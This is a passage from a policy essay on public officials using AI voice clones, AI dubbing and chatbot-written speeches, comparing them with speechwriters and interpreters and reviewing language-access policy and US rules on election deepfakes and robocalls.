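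Voice clones do badly by these standards. Most listeners know that a speechwriter may have written a good joke in a politician's speech, but in 2023 few had learned to suspect that a politician's fluent Mandarin might be AI-generated. A clone also gives listeners a false impression of who the mayor is.

But speechwriters don't always live up to their own standards. For *Ghosting Authenticity* (2011), Bruss interviewed Alan Perlman, who wrote for executives at General Motors and Kraft Foods. Perlman thought an executive could say "I recall reading a speech by Winston Churchill" without having read it, provided the audience would find it plausible. An executive who says this knowing it is false is lying under either definition given earlier, and having a professional write the line doesn't excuse it. So a voice clone could be no worse than some speechwriting and still be dishonest.

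### What a speaker learns by reading aloud

Defenders of speechwriting care less about who wrote the words than about whether the speaker adopts them as their own and answers for them. *Wordsmiths and the Business of Rhetoric*, a study of the profession, recounts that when someone asked Ted Sorensen, John F. Kennedy's speechwriter, whether he had written Kennedy's line about what you can do for your country, he replied, "Ask not." Whoever wrote it, Kennedy chose to say it to the nation, and people rightly treat it as his position. In Goffman's terms, the speechwriter is an author, while the president is both principal and animator.

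Reading a text aloud gives the speaker a chance to object to it, though it doesn't prove that the speaker has adopted it. Halfway through a speech during the 1920 presidential campaign, Harding told the crowd that he had never seen the text before and added, "I don't believe what I just said." Roosevelt told an aide in 1932 that he couldn't deliver a speech he had "never even read". He then opened his address to the Democratic convention with the first page of that aide's draft, so he may not have applied this principle strictly.

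Knapp and Hulbert also describe the head of a $50 billion company who read out a speech about ethical issues in her industry without having seen it before. Afterwards her speechwriter took the host aside and admitted that he had finished it late. He told a reporter much the same, but the reporter's story credited the words to her alone. She still heard every sentence in a language she understood and could have stopped at any of them, whereas a mayor whose voice clone reads a script might never see or hear any of it.

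Delivery can also reveal whether speakers understand or believe what they are saying. Bruss cites a warning from Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political rhetoric, that candidates who can say other people's words with conviction have an advantage over those "whose tone and inflections betray the act of deception". Jamieson was worried about good actors, but she assumed that bad ones give themselves away. Speakers often stress the wrong word in a sentence they don't understand, and they may rush through one they dislike. Perlman's clients sometimes avoided the problem by refusing to read anything that didn't sound like them. The software supplies a clone's delivery, so a hesitant or unconvinced official can sound as sure as any other. AI dubbing can preserve more of the official's own delivery.

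### Speeches that a chatbot wrote

Reading a speech aloud can require little attention. In July 2026 Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of the legislature in New Brunswick, Canada, was criticising a bill about an advocate for utility customers when he read out, "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section." This was a chatbot's note about its own draft, and it went on to explain that the new version would sound more like a legislative speech. *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all* (Beschizza, 2026) reports that Oliver carried on without noticing and that nobody in the chamber reacted. People on the internet were the first to notice. The columnist Justin Ling, quoted in the article, called the speech facile and argued that Canadians would hate the idea of chatbots thinking for politicians even if the technology had no other faults.

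Oliver is answerable for the speech because he gave it, but he had clearly not adopted it in the way Świątczak-Wasilewska's speechwriters require. Delivering it himself at least exposed this. If his office had put the same text through a translation program and a voice clone, Oliver would not have had to read the sentence, and only listeners who knew the other language could have caught it.

Most AI-written text contains no such giveaway. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of it reaches the British and Swedish parliaments. They began with 1,400 British written statements and 1,400 Swedish motions from before chatbots were in general use. A language model summarised each document, and models then wrote new documents from the summaries, much as a politician might ask a chatbot to expand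 a few main points. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the human texts from the generated ones by their words and pairs of words. On paragraphs outside its training data, it was right 95% of the time in English and 97% in Swedish. They then applied it to 4,209 British statements and 13,565 Swedish motions dating from 2021 to April 2026.

| Share of documents flagged as AI-written | Britain, 2021 | Britain, 2026 | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 |
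|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document judged as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| At least one paragraph flagged | 2.4% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The earliest figures are essentially false alarms, because ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022. In Britain the share with a flagged paragraph had already reached 3.5% for 2022 as a whole, so changes in subject or style may explain a small part of the later rise to 15.5%, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. Suvanto and colleagues also searched the documents for the names of chatbots and related terms, but found none that disclosed the use of AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, recommends labelling AI-assisted documents, but its guidelines are not binding.

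Suvanto and colleagues deliberately chose written documents over transcripts, so their study doesn't measure how often politicians read AI text aloud. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) nevertheless called the documents speeches. The classifier also can't detect how carefully anyone checked a passage. A member of parliament who asked a chatbot for a draft, argued with the chatbot and rewrote half the text has adopted the result at least as fully as the executive who read out a speech she hadn't seen beforehand. European Union law also considers human involvement, exempting AI-generated text from labelling when a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

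Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, California, has been open about his use of AI. *Liberal mayor proudly outsources part of his job to ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2025) describes how his aides ask ChatGPT for talking points before events such as business openings. Mahan also uses background memos written by ChatGPT, and he insists that a person verify the output. Because talking points are not a full script, he has to supply at least some of the wording himself. This practice satisfies the defenders' conditions about as well as working with a human speechwriter does.

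Someone who watches Mahan open a restaurant may not have read about any of this. But the mayor is really there and speaking, so the possible mistake is small, perhaps thinking that he did his own research. The people who answered Adams's calls could make the more basic mistake of thinking he had spoken to them.

### Approving a translation one cannot read

Mahan can read his talking points, but Adams could not have read the Mandarin script. He could still adopt it if adoption means agreeing to answer for the text, which a mayor can do in any language, just as he answers for a bridge without checking the engineers' calculations. If adoption means agreeing with the text's content, he can agree with the English script, but he has to take someone else's word that the Mandarin means the same thing.

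This makes little difference for the date and address of a job fair. If a translator gets the address wrong, nobody will think the mayor holds a mistaken opinion about it. It matters more when the wording contains a promise. If the English script says that tenants "may qualify" for help with their rent, and the translation says that they do qualify, Mandarin speakers hear the mayor promise them money in what sounds like his own voice, which he never agreed to do. Most of Riley and Brown's students would presumably hold him to it. If he blamed the translator, tenants could fairly answer that they hadn't heard one.

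An official who approves such a text is therefore adopting words he knows only through other people, and his approval is only as reliable as their checks. One established check is back-translation, in which a second translator translates the Mandarin back into English without seeing the original script. A mayor who reads and approves the result knows a good deal about what his clone will say, probably more than Harding knew about his own speech. He still can't judge the tone, so he also needs a Mandarin speaker to listen to the finished recording. New York's Yiddish call was garbled, which suggests that no competent Yiddish speaker listened to the recording, or that nobody acted on what the listener heard.

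An official who skips these steps is still responsible. During Ron Paul's 2012 presidential campaign, newspapers returned to racist passages in political newsletters published under his name about twenty years earlier. His spokesman said that Paul "did not write, edit or authorize" them and accepted responsibility only for not paying closer attention. A commentary in Forbes replied that anyone who publishes a personal newsletter has to make sure it reflects his views. The same surely applies to a mayor who lets his staff use his voice. People who hear a politician's voice have less reason than newsletter readers to suspect that someone else produced the message.

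### Interpreters, voice-over and dubbing

Interpreters look like a better precedent than speechwriters because, like AI voices used for translation, they put an official's message into a language the official doesn't know. They normally speak in the first person. When a French minister says in French that she welcomes an agreement, the interpreter says in English, "I welcome this agreement." The audience can hear two people, so nobody concludes that the interpreter has a view on the agreement or that the minister speaks English.

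Voice-over, which is common in television news, works similarly. The speaker's voice stays faintly audible while someone else reads the translation over it. Conventional dubbing removes the original voice, but viewers have other clues. The dubbed voice is not the one they know from elsewhere, it doesn't quite fit the lips, and people who grew up with dubbed films know that the American actors aren't speaking their language. In each case, the use of "I" is harmless because the audience can tell that someone else is supplying the voice.

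| Form of help | Has the official said the message aloud? | How can the audience tell that someone or something else is involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Speechwriter | Yes | Most people know that politicians use speechwriters |
| Interpreter | Yes, in another language | They hear a second person |
| Voice-over | Yes, in another language | They hear the original voice underneath |
| Conventional dubbing | Yes, in another language | The voice is unfamiliar and doesn't quite match the lips |
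| AI dubbing with a voice clone | Yes, in another language | From a label, or because they know the official doesn't speak the language |
| Voice clone reading a script | Not necessarily | From a label, or because they know the official doesn't speak the language |

The problem can arise without software. Suppose New York had hired a Mandarin-speaking actor to say on the telephone, in his own voice, "Hello, this is Mayor Adams." Anyone who didn't know what Adams sounds like could have made the same mistake. Manoj Tiwari's party did something similar in Delhi when it used a human impressionist for his Haryanvi video. Officials can also use a clone the way broadcasters use voice-over. If a call opened with a few seconds of the mayor speaking English, followed by an announcement that a translation came next, listeners would know roughly what they were hearing, even if the translation sounded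 like him.

An undisclosed clone sounds like the speaker, so listeners lose their main clue that they are hearing an interpretation. Using a clone can also remove the judgement of a human interpreter, who understands both languages and can ask the speaker what an ambiguous sentence means. If an interpreter says something odd or offensive, listeners can suspect a mistake and ask to hear it again, but if the clone says it, they have every reason to blame the mayor.

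People may well pay more attention to the mayor than to a stranger reading on his behalf, and a supporter of the calls might argue that this is the reason to remove the second voice. But interpreters don't provide that benefit, so their long acceptance can't justify the clone. New York could have asked a Mandarin-speaking employee to record the same announcement and say that it came from the mayor, so the case for cloning his voice has to rest on what that recording would have lacked.

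## What the official's own voice adds to language access

A call in an official's cloned voice offers listeners three benefits: information in a language they understand, speech instead of text, and the official's own voice. People who defend Eric Adams's calls to New Yorkers tend to treat these as a single benefit, access. Only the third requires a voice clone, and the evidence for it is much weaker than for the other two. A recording by a Mandarin-speaking employee would have given New Yorkers the same date and address in speech they could follow, though not in Adams's voice.

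### Who needs another language

The standard for language access in a bill now before the US House, U.S. Congress' *Language Access for All Act of 2026* (2026), is that people must be able to "meaningfully access" federal services, which takes more than a translated web page. American agencies describe the people who need language access as having limited English proficiency, which usually means that they report speaking English less than "very well". About 28.5 million people aged five and over had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), and about half of the adults among them report having faced a language barrier in health care. Velázquez (2026), in *El español pierde peso en el Gobierno de Trump*, gives a Migration Policy Institute figure of 27.4 million for 2025, and both figures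 amount to roughly one person in twelve.

*Language Assistance Options for Immigrants in New York City* (Pi, 2026) explains to immigrant readers that city agencies offer free interpretation. But an interpreter at the counter only helps people who already know to go there. Adams's argument about hiring halls concerned how people find out, and calling them in their own language is a sensible way to tell them.

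The federal government has meanwhile been withdrawing from this work. In 2000 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. President Trump revoked that order in March 2025 with one that made English the country's official language. Attorney General Pam Bondi gave agencies instructions for carrying out the new order in a Justice Department memo, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025). She wrote that the department would rescind its earlier guidance, suspend its language-access website and lead an effort to "minimize non-essential multilingual services". The memo did not require agencies to stop translating, but some cut back sharply. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS reduced multilingual services after Trump order* that the Internal Revenue Service went from 20 supported languages to seven.

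On 12 November 2026 the department went further, writing in new guidance that "Agencies should strive to operate solely in English" (quoted from the Washington Sun in Political Wire's *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only*, 2026). Agencies may still use other languages where the law requires it or their work depends on it. According to Velázquez, the guidance covers public announcements, forms, websites, outreach programmes and AI tools.

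The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, points out that the order and the 2025 memo bind only federal agencies. State and local bodies that take federal money, such as a mayor's office, therefore keep their existing obligations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids them to discriminate by race, colour or national origin.

These obligations are getting harder to enforce, though. Federal agencies used to treat a policy as discriminatory if it harmed people of one national origin much more than others, even when nobody intended that. This standard, called disparate impact, suits language cases because an office that prints a form only in English is rarely trying to exclude anyone. The Justice Department abandoned it in the 2025 memo, arguing that the Supreme Court had limited Title VI to intentional discrimination. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security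 withdrew its language guidance for the bodies it funds. Ten days later the health department deleted disparate impact from its Title VI rules, according to LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers. Three Democratic senators introduced legislation that month to protect language access at federal agencies, according to Maui Now's *Hirono co-sponsors bill to protect federal language access services* (2026). The House bill would give each agency a year to comply.

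As federal services in languages other than English shrink, a city's calls in Mandarin or Haitian Creole are more valuable than they were in 2023. That strengthens the case for translating the message, but not for using any particular voice.

### Speech, and the mayor's speech

Many people who need a translation are also better served by hearing it. According to ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), election leaflets and emails are often useless to people who have impaired sight, read poorly or aren't native speakers. ElevenLabs sells synthetic speech, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, but the claim is plainly true of people who can't read the leaflet.

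ElevenLabs's leading example comes from Brazil, where the Superior Electoral Court worked with the company to add speech to its "Electoral Assistant" ahead of the October 2026 elections. Citizens can get official information by voice through the court's website, its app and WhatsApp. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the assistant sounds like a judge or a politician, and a voter looking for a polling station would probably gain little if it did. ElevenLabs screens the samples that customers upload and tries to block clones of public officials and candidates, so an office that wants to use its own official's voice presumably has to make a special arrangement.

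The official's voice might still help. People decide within seconds whether to hang up on an automated call, and a familiar voice could keep some of them on the line. A message from the mayor may also seem more important than one from an agency they have never heard of.

The first of these reasons applies only to listeners who recognise the voice. Tang and Groh's listeners mostly failed to recognise public figures, and New Yorkers who follow the news in Mandarin or Yiddish have probably heard Adams speak less than most. For them, the call's authority would come mainly from the words "this is Mayor Adams", and an employee can convey nearly all of it by saying "I'm calling on behalf of Mayor Adams".

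Adams's evidence doesn't separate the effect of his voice from the effect of the language. People at hiring halls thanked him for calls in their own language, but an employee could have made those calls. The figures City Hall released count calls, not people who listened to the end or found a job. The experiments on Spanish-speaking candidates show that native-sounding speech can win a politician support, but they measured what people thought of the speaker. A higher opinion of the mayor benefits him, while the benefit to listeners depends on whether his voice makes them more likely to pay attention, understand the message or act on it.

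New York could have tested, at little extra cost, whether the mayor's voice improves access. Of the just over 5,000 calls it placed in Spanish, half could have used the clone and half a Spanish-speaking employee reading the same script. If about half of the people who answer such calls normally listen to the end, two groups of 2,500 are large enough to detect a difference of about four percentage points. The city could also have asked people at the hiring events which call they had received. There were too few Mandarin calls for this test, because with about 80 people in each group it could have detected only a gap of more than twenty points. Any city that plans to make cloned calls regularly could run such a trial in the first week, and should do so before claiming that the mayor's voice improves access.

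A cloned voice can also make a message harder to follow, as it did in New York's Yiddish call. When the software handles a language badly, using the official's voice can keep listeners from getting the information.

### Errors in translation

A message has to be translated before an official or an AI-generated voice can read it aloud in another language. Bondi's memo encouraged agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation", mainly to save money. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) contrasts this with the federal government's own guide to translation technology, which tells agencies not to rely on machine translation alone. "All translations should be checked by a competent human translator," the guide says. The memo didn't mention human checking, and the Justice Department declined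 to comment when Nextgov asked how agencies should manage the risk.

Sonny Hashmi, a former General Services Administration official who now works for a software company, told Nextgov that AI translation generally gets less accurate as the text gets more specialised, as with legal and policy documents. Hashmi gave the example of a person who misunderstands the instructions on a form and misses out on a benefit. Public announcements are often full of specialised language, because programme names and the conditions for joining have exact meanings that everyday words don't convey.

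The risk also varies by language. Translation systems learn from existing text, and far more of it exists in Spanish than in Haitian Creole or Yiddish. Speech software has the same problem with recordings. Messages in smaller languages are therefore more likely to be translated badly and read aloud badly, and a city government is less likely to employ someone who would notice. An official might also decide that New York's 23 calls in Haitian Creole didn't justify paying a professional reviewer.

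A person has to review both the translation and the finished audio, because a translator who sees only the text can't know how the software will pronounce it. One bilingual employee can check both by listening to the recording while following the original script.

Requiring review also means that speakers of a language may get no translation if the city has no reviewer for it. Michael Boyce, who formerly ran the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security, wants agencies to test AI translations and get feedback from users, but he also told Nextgov that not using the tools creates risks. An unchecked translation of a job-fair notice is probably better than an English call that the listener can't follow. The same isn't true of an evacuation order, because a mistranslated street name could send people towards a fire.

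Bondi also told agencies that essential translations should be accurate and carry a clear note that the English version is authoritative. The note is much more useful to a lawyer than to readers who need the translation because they can't read English, and who now bear the risk of any mistake in it.

### A mayor's English and a prime minister's Tamil

Yokosuka, a Japanese port city south-west of Tokyo, used video for something similar to New York's calls. Its digital management department made an AI avatar of the mayor, Katsuaki Kamiji, to give announcements in English, Tokyo Weekender reported. The city released the first video in April 2024. The avatar copied the mayor's face and voice and moved its mouth to match the English words, according to SoraNews24's *Japanese mayor suddenly speaks fluent English with AI video* (2024). An article reproduced in Deep Yokosuka's *AI mayor* (2024) calls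 the project the first attempt of its kind by a Japanese local government.

Yokosuka has 7,000 long-term foreign residents and another 20,000 people at its American naval base, according to Arab News Japan. Official paperwork in Japan is difficult for anyone whose Japanese is weak, so announcements in English would help many of them. The video also advertised the city. Japan's population is falling, cities compete for residents, and Yokosuka hoped to persuade foreigners to settle there permanently.

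Mayor Kamiji said he was "basically unable to converse in English", that watching the avatar felt like watching himself speak, and that it would "surely pluck at viewers' heartstrings". He explained the purpose of using the official's own voice more clearly than Adams did. Kamiji wanted viewers to feel that the mayor was addressing them personally, which may be a reasonable aim for a city trying to attract residents. But viewers don't need that feeling to understand a notice about tax returns, which a subtitled video or an English-speaking employee could have explained perfectly well. The mayor's voice adds warmth, which benefits the city at least as much as the viewer.

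His admission also served as partial disclosure. People who read the news coverage knew that the mayor couldn't speak English and that the figure on screen was an avatar. A sailor who saw the clip on a friend's phone would know this only if the video explained it. Adams's remarks to reporters had the same limitation, but Kamiji's audience was more likely to hear about the software because the city presented the avatar as a novelty from the start.

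Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, avoided the problem almost completely. In December 2023 he spoke in Hindi to an audience in Varanasi that included many visitors from the Tamil-speaking south, and told them they could listen through earphones to an AI translation into Tamil as he talked. They could see and hear him speaking Hindi, so nobody had reason to think he knew Tamil. The arrangement resembled ordinary interpreting, with software in place of the interpreter, and announcing it did not stop anyone from following the speech.

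### Restored voices

Disabled legislators have used the same technology for a different purpose. Jennifer Wexton, a Democrat from Virginia, addressed the US House of Representatives in July 2024 using a clone of her earlier voice, after progressive supranuclear palsy, a degenerative brain disease, had badly damaged her speech.

Jane Campbell did the same in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, on 13 October 2026. Campbell, a campaigner for disabled people's rights, has spinal muscular atrophy, which weakens the muscles and has made it hard for her to speak. *Pour la première fois, l'IA aide une parlementaire britannique* (2026), an AFP report in Le Courrier du Vietnam, describes her as the first person to deliver a speech in the British Parliament with an AI-generated voice. She opened her speech in a health debate by explaining that the technology would let her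 take part with the voice she had before her disability damaged it. She then introduced "Baroness Campbell version 2.0", and her cloned voice delivered the rest.

ElevenLabs made the clone and adjusted it with her until it sounded the way she wanted. Gabi Leibowitz, a speech therapist by training who works for the company, said that thirty seconds of audio can be enough to recreate a voice, but that the best clones need thirty minutes to an hour. Before AI, a patient had to be well enough to record nearly 400 sentences, and the result still sounded rather robotic.

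Campbell needed permission from the committee that oversees the chamber's procedures. In 2012 the same committee had allowed her assistant to read her speeches for her when necessary, an exception to a 1707 rule that keeps non-members out of the chamber. So for fourteen years the Lords had been able to hear Campbell's arguments, in English, from a human reader. The clone added her voice, but no new information or language. Members normally speak for themselves in debates, so a member who has to speak through somebody else is at a disadvantage. Campbell gains the most from the clone, but she has a strong claim to that benefit because illness took away something that the other members still have.

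Restoring a voice also misleads listeners far less than adding a language. Listeners who hear Campbell's clone can correctly conclude that she speaks English, understands every word and once sounded like this. Their one likely mistake is to think that she is producing the sound at that moment, and she corrected that in advance. She can also hear any error and object immediately. Adams's clone gave listeners reason to think that he could speak Mandarin. He never could, and he couldn't have told whether the clone was speaking it correctly.

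A restored voice can still deceive people. Voters have an interest in whether a president or a mayor is well enough to do the job, and a clone used without explanation could make a gravely ill official sound vigorous on the radio. Neither Wexton nor Campbell misled people this way, since both were open about their conditions. But the sympathy people rightly feel for a disabled legislator doesn't automatically extend to officials who want to sound younger or healthier, or to a mayor who never learned Mandarin, since not speaking a language isn't a disability.

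### Whether a notice would cost listeners anything

Adams defended the undisclosed calls by pointing to the people they reached. That would justify not disclosing the software only if disclosure made the calls less useful to listeners. A sentence such as "This is a computer translation in the mayor's voice" takes about four seconds to say and doesn't change the date or address given in the call. Campbell and Modi told their audiences about the AI and then continued their speeches. Bondi, who is not enthusiastic about translation, wants federal translations to carry a notice about the status of the English text, so she evidently doesn't think an extra sentence makes them unusable.

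However, both speakers had an audience in the room, whereas someone who answers the phone can hang up. Some people may do so as soon as they hear that a computer is talking, and so miss both the address and a job fair they might have attended. Their reason for hanging up would matter less than that loss of access.

How far the risk of driving people away justifies omitting a notice about AI depends on what else the city could do. An employee could record the message instead, and then no notice would be necessary. Cost is a poor excuse for not doing this with a handful of short announcements in five languages, but a better one for a city that has to send urgent warnings in thirty languages in the middle of the night, when it may have nobody available to read them. Even then, the city could use a stock synthetic voice that imitates no one. Listeners would not think that the mayor had learned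 their language, though they might still want to know that a computer had translated the warning.

Suppose a trial found that more people listened to the mayor's clone than to an employee, but that the advantage vanished once the call explained the software. People may dislike AI and stop listening to anything that mentions it, in which case the city might fairly try a different wording or put the explanation after the address. Or they may have been listening because they believed the mayor had learned to speak to them in Mandarin. The extra listeners would then have come from that false belief, and the city would have to justify misleading people for their own good, which is much harder than justifying language access.

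## American rules on advertising, automated calls and deepfakes

No federal rule required New York to tell people that software had made the mayor's voice, and the federal robocall rules in force in July 2026 still contained no such requirement. Lawmakers who worried about AI voices in 2023 mostly feared that candidates would put words in their opponents' mouths. Clyde Vanel, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, had introduced a bill to require disclosure of AI in political advertisements. He had not yet considered an elected official who clones his own voice to reach people in other languages, according to POLITICO's *Greetings from Mayor Adams, generated by AI, in different languages*. "Elections, that's clear," Vanel said, but lawmakers were still wrestling with the wider uses. At that day's press conference, Adams had thanked Vanel by name as someone who had "embraced technology",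 according to the transcript from the New York City Mayor's Office (2023).

Legislators have since passed many laws on AI voices, most of them about elections. The robocall rules apply to a city's calls, but they mainly govern whether a caller may phone people at all, and they treat a mayor's cloned voice much like any other recording.

### Who paid and who approved

Political advertisements in the United States have long had to name whoever paid for them. In 2002 Congress also required candidates to state their approval of their own radio and television advertisements ("I approve this message"). Under both rules, voters learn who the principal is, in Goffman's sense, but not how the campaign made the advertisement. A candidate could follow both rules in a radio advertisement that used a clone of their voice speaking Mandarin, and listeners could still believe that the candidate spoke Mandarin.

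It is less clear whether the clone could speak the approval. For radio, the statute requires "an audio statement by the candidate". A campaign lawyer could argue that an authorised clone's statement is the candidate's own, much as a letter signed by machine is still the president's letter. The better reading is that the candidate has to say it personally. Congress wanted candidates to take responsibility aloud for their negative advertisements, and the statement would be weak evidence of approval if staff could generate it without asking. A recording isn't perfect proof either, because a campaign can reuse an old one, but the candidate must have said the sentence at least once. Candidates could still advertise in other languages under this stricter reading, because they could learn one sentence by ear in a few minutes, even in Mandarin.

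The Federal Election Commission, which enforces these rules, decided in 2024 not to write new ones for AI. It said the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers AI as it does any other technology. That ban stops candidates from falsely claiming to speak for a rival, so a candidate who clones their own voice doesn't break it. None of these rules applied to the New York calls, because they were not campaign messages.

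### State laws on AI in campaigns

By early 2026, 26 states had laws on deepfakes in political campaigns, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in WBUR's *Republican candidate for Mass. governor uses AI-assisted ad in unregulated landscape*. The conference divides these laws into bans and disclosure requirements, but for officials who clone their own voices, what triggers the law matters more. Some states regulate any AI-generated content in a political advertisement, while others' laws apply only if the person imitated did not consent or the maker intended harm.

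| State | When the law applies | Does it cover a candidate's own clone? |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | A paid political advertisement contains audio, images or video made wholly or substantially with AI | Yes, and the advertisement needs a notice |
| Wisconsin | Campaign audio or video contains material substantially produced by generative AI | Yes, and audio needs a notice at the beginning and the end |
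| Minnesota | Someone spreads a deepfake near an election, made without the depicted person's consent and meant to injure a candidate or influence the result | No, because the candidate consented |
| Florida | AI content in a political advertisement appears to show a real person doing something that didn't happen, and its maker meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue | Only if the advertisement is meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue |

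A consent test suits cases in which a campaign imitates an opponent's voice, as happened in Massachusetts in January 2026. On the day Governor Maura Healey launched her re-election campaign, Republican challenger Brian Shortsleeve posted a fake radio advertisement in which an AI copy of her voice boasted about high electricity rates and departing employers. His campaign called it a parody, and WBUR reports that Massachusetts campaign finance law did not address AI. A law like Minnesota's could apply because Healey had not consented, but the same test would allow Adams's calls because he had agreed to the use of his voice. European Union law has no consent test of this kind.

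A bill before the Massachusetts Senate would let people whose voice or likeness appears in a deceptive election message go to court to stop it. If a candidate made such a message with an authorised clone of their own voice, only the candidate, and not the voters it deceived, could sue under that provision.

Florida's law differs because it can protect a candidate other than the one whose voice the advertisement uses. A Florida candidate who used a clone of their own voice to attack a rival in Spanish, much as Manoj Tiwari's video did in Haryanvi, might well have to label the advertisement. The law would not require a label if the same candidate used the clone to promise better schools, even though listeners would be just as wrong to think the candidate spoke Spanish.

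All four laws are limited to elections. Even in Michigan, a city's notice about a hiring hall is not a political advertisement. New York's 2024 law, which requires a notice on deceptive AI-made media in political communications, would not have covered the hiring calls either. This gives incumbents an advantage, because a mayor can send unlabelled messages in a cloned voice at public expense in the months before an election, while a challenger in Michigan who uses a cloned voice in a paid advertisement has to label it.

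These laws also face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. In August 2025 a court struck down a California law that prohibited deceptive election content "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects. The law required a disclaimer even on satire and parody, which the court found too burdensome, WBUR reports. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's law because of who was suing and how long they had waited. The decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

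Neither ruling was about a candidate's use of their own clone. Michigan's approach probably has a better chance in court than California's ban, because a short factual label restricts speech much less and courts have long accepted laws that require campaigns to name their sponsors. A label on official communications should be even easier to defend. The First Amendment protects private speakers from the government, but a city announcing a job fair is part of the government, and a state that required its cities to label cloned calls would be instructing its own local authorities. The constitutional problems with deepfake laws are therefore a poor reason to leave official speech out of labeling rules.

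### What the robocall rules require

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service, confirmed that these words cover AI-generated voices, including clones. It released the ruling on 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the fake call in President Biden's voice. The FCC reasoned that cloned voices are artificial because "a person is not speaking them". This is true whether or not the person imitated has given permission.

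The headline of the FCC's announcement, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", overstates the ruling, because the calls are still lawful in an emergency, under an exemption or when the recipient has consented in advance. The FCC also argued, optimistically, that asking for consent gives people "the knowledge that they should be cautious" about the calls they then receive. Someone who gives the city a phone number to hear about jobs has consented to calls without learning that the mayor's voice on them may be a clone.

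According to eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, which gives the rules as of 20 July 2026, a caller needs prior consent to play an artificial or prerecorded message to a mobile phone, except in an emergency. A caller with no commercial purpose can make up to three such calls to a home line in 30 days without consent, provided it honours requests to stop. Every message must begin by clearly identifying whoever is responsible for the call, and must include a phone number. Calls that rely on the home-line exemption must also offer, within two seconds of the identification, an automated way to opt out.

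Different levels of government have different obligations. The act applies to "any person", which American courts presume excludes a sovereign government unless Congress indicates otherwise. In *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2020), the FCC therefore concluded that the federal government and the states need no consent for official calls. Cities, counties and towns are not sovereign, so the act applies to them. It also applies to contractors at every level of government, as the FCC (2020) stressed when it announced the decision, although courts may give some contractors part of the government's immunity.

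| Who makes the official call | Is consent needed to call a mobile phone? | Is consent needed to call a home line? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal or state government | No | No |
| City, county or town | Yes, except in an emergency | Not for up to three non-commercial calls in 30 days |
| Contractor for any of these | Yes, except in an emergency or where a court grants immunity | Not for up to three non-commercial calls in 30 days |

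The governor of New York could therefore use a voice clone to call every mobile phone in the state in Mandarin without anyone's consent, but the mayor of New York City could not. This difference comes from legal doctrine about sovereignty, not from which official is more likely to mislead people. The exemption covers only official business, so it doesn't apply to a governor's re-election calls. The FCC also limited its reasoning to the act's consent provisions, so a governor can't assume an exemption from the identification rules.

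In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial judges hearing lawsuits under the act don't have to follow the FCC's interpretations of it. A judge could now decide independently whether a city counts as a "person".

### Applying the rules to New York

The act probably already covered Adams's calls when he told reporters about them, almost four months before the FCC's ruling on AI voices. The city prepared its messages in advance and played them automatically, so the voice was prerecorded even if someone disputed that it was artificial. The FCC also said its ruling confirmed what the act already meant, and cited a federal appeals court that had interpreted "artificial voice" the same way in 2023.

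To identify the caller, the FCC looks at who physically placed a call and who decided its content, recipients and timing. City Hall was evidently responsible for the message, and it would probably count as the caller even if a contractor operated the dialler. Supplying the voice software is not enough to make ElevenLabs the caller. Because New York City is a local government, it did not share the state's exemption.

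The city needed consent to call mobile phones, since a job fair is not an emergency, which the rules define as a situation affecting people's health and safety. It could call home lines without consent if it kept within the limit of three calls and offered a way to opt out, because it was not selling anything and the invitation was therefore not advertising. Under the FCC's 2020 order, people count as consenting if they gave the government their number so that it could contact them there, unless they have since told it not to. Someone who had left a mobile number with a city jobs office had probably consented to a call about jobs, but the city did not have consent to call mobile numbers from a purchased list.

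City Hall's figures break the calls down by language, but not by type of phone or how the city got the phone numbers, so they can't show whether it complied. The act lets people sue for $500 for each unlawful call. If all of the roughly 5,500 calls had gone to mobile phones without consent, damages could have totaled about $2.75 million, roughly 86 times what the city reportedly spent on the project.

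The duty to identify the caller comes closest to what critics of the calls wanted. The clone's statement "This is Mayor Adams" arguably satisfies it, because the rule allows a message to name an individual and Adams was responsible for the call, though naming the City of New York would have been safer. With either wording, a listener could learn who was responsible and still wrongly believe that the mayor had spoken Mandarin. The garbled Yiddish call may not have identified anybody clearly enough to comply.

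The act treats artificial and prerecorded voices alike, so the city would have needed the same consent and identification if a Mandarin-speaking employee had recorded the message. The federal rules therefore gave New York no reason to prefer an employee's recording, which would have misled nobody, to an AI-generated voice.

### The notice that the FCC proposed

In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers who use an AI-generated voice to disclose this at the beginning of each call. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), defines an AI-generated call as one that uses machine learning or other computational technology to produce the voice or text. That would include an authorised clone of a mayor's voice, since the definition does not depend on consent or an intention to deceive. The FCC also acknowledged that its existing rules did not require callers to disclose the technology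 they used.

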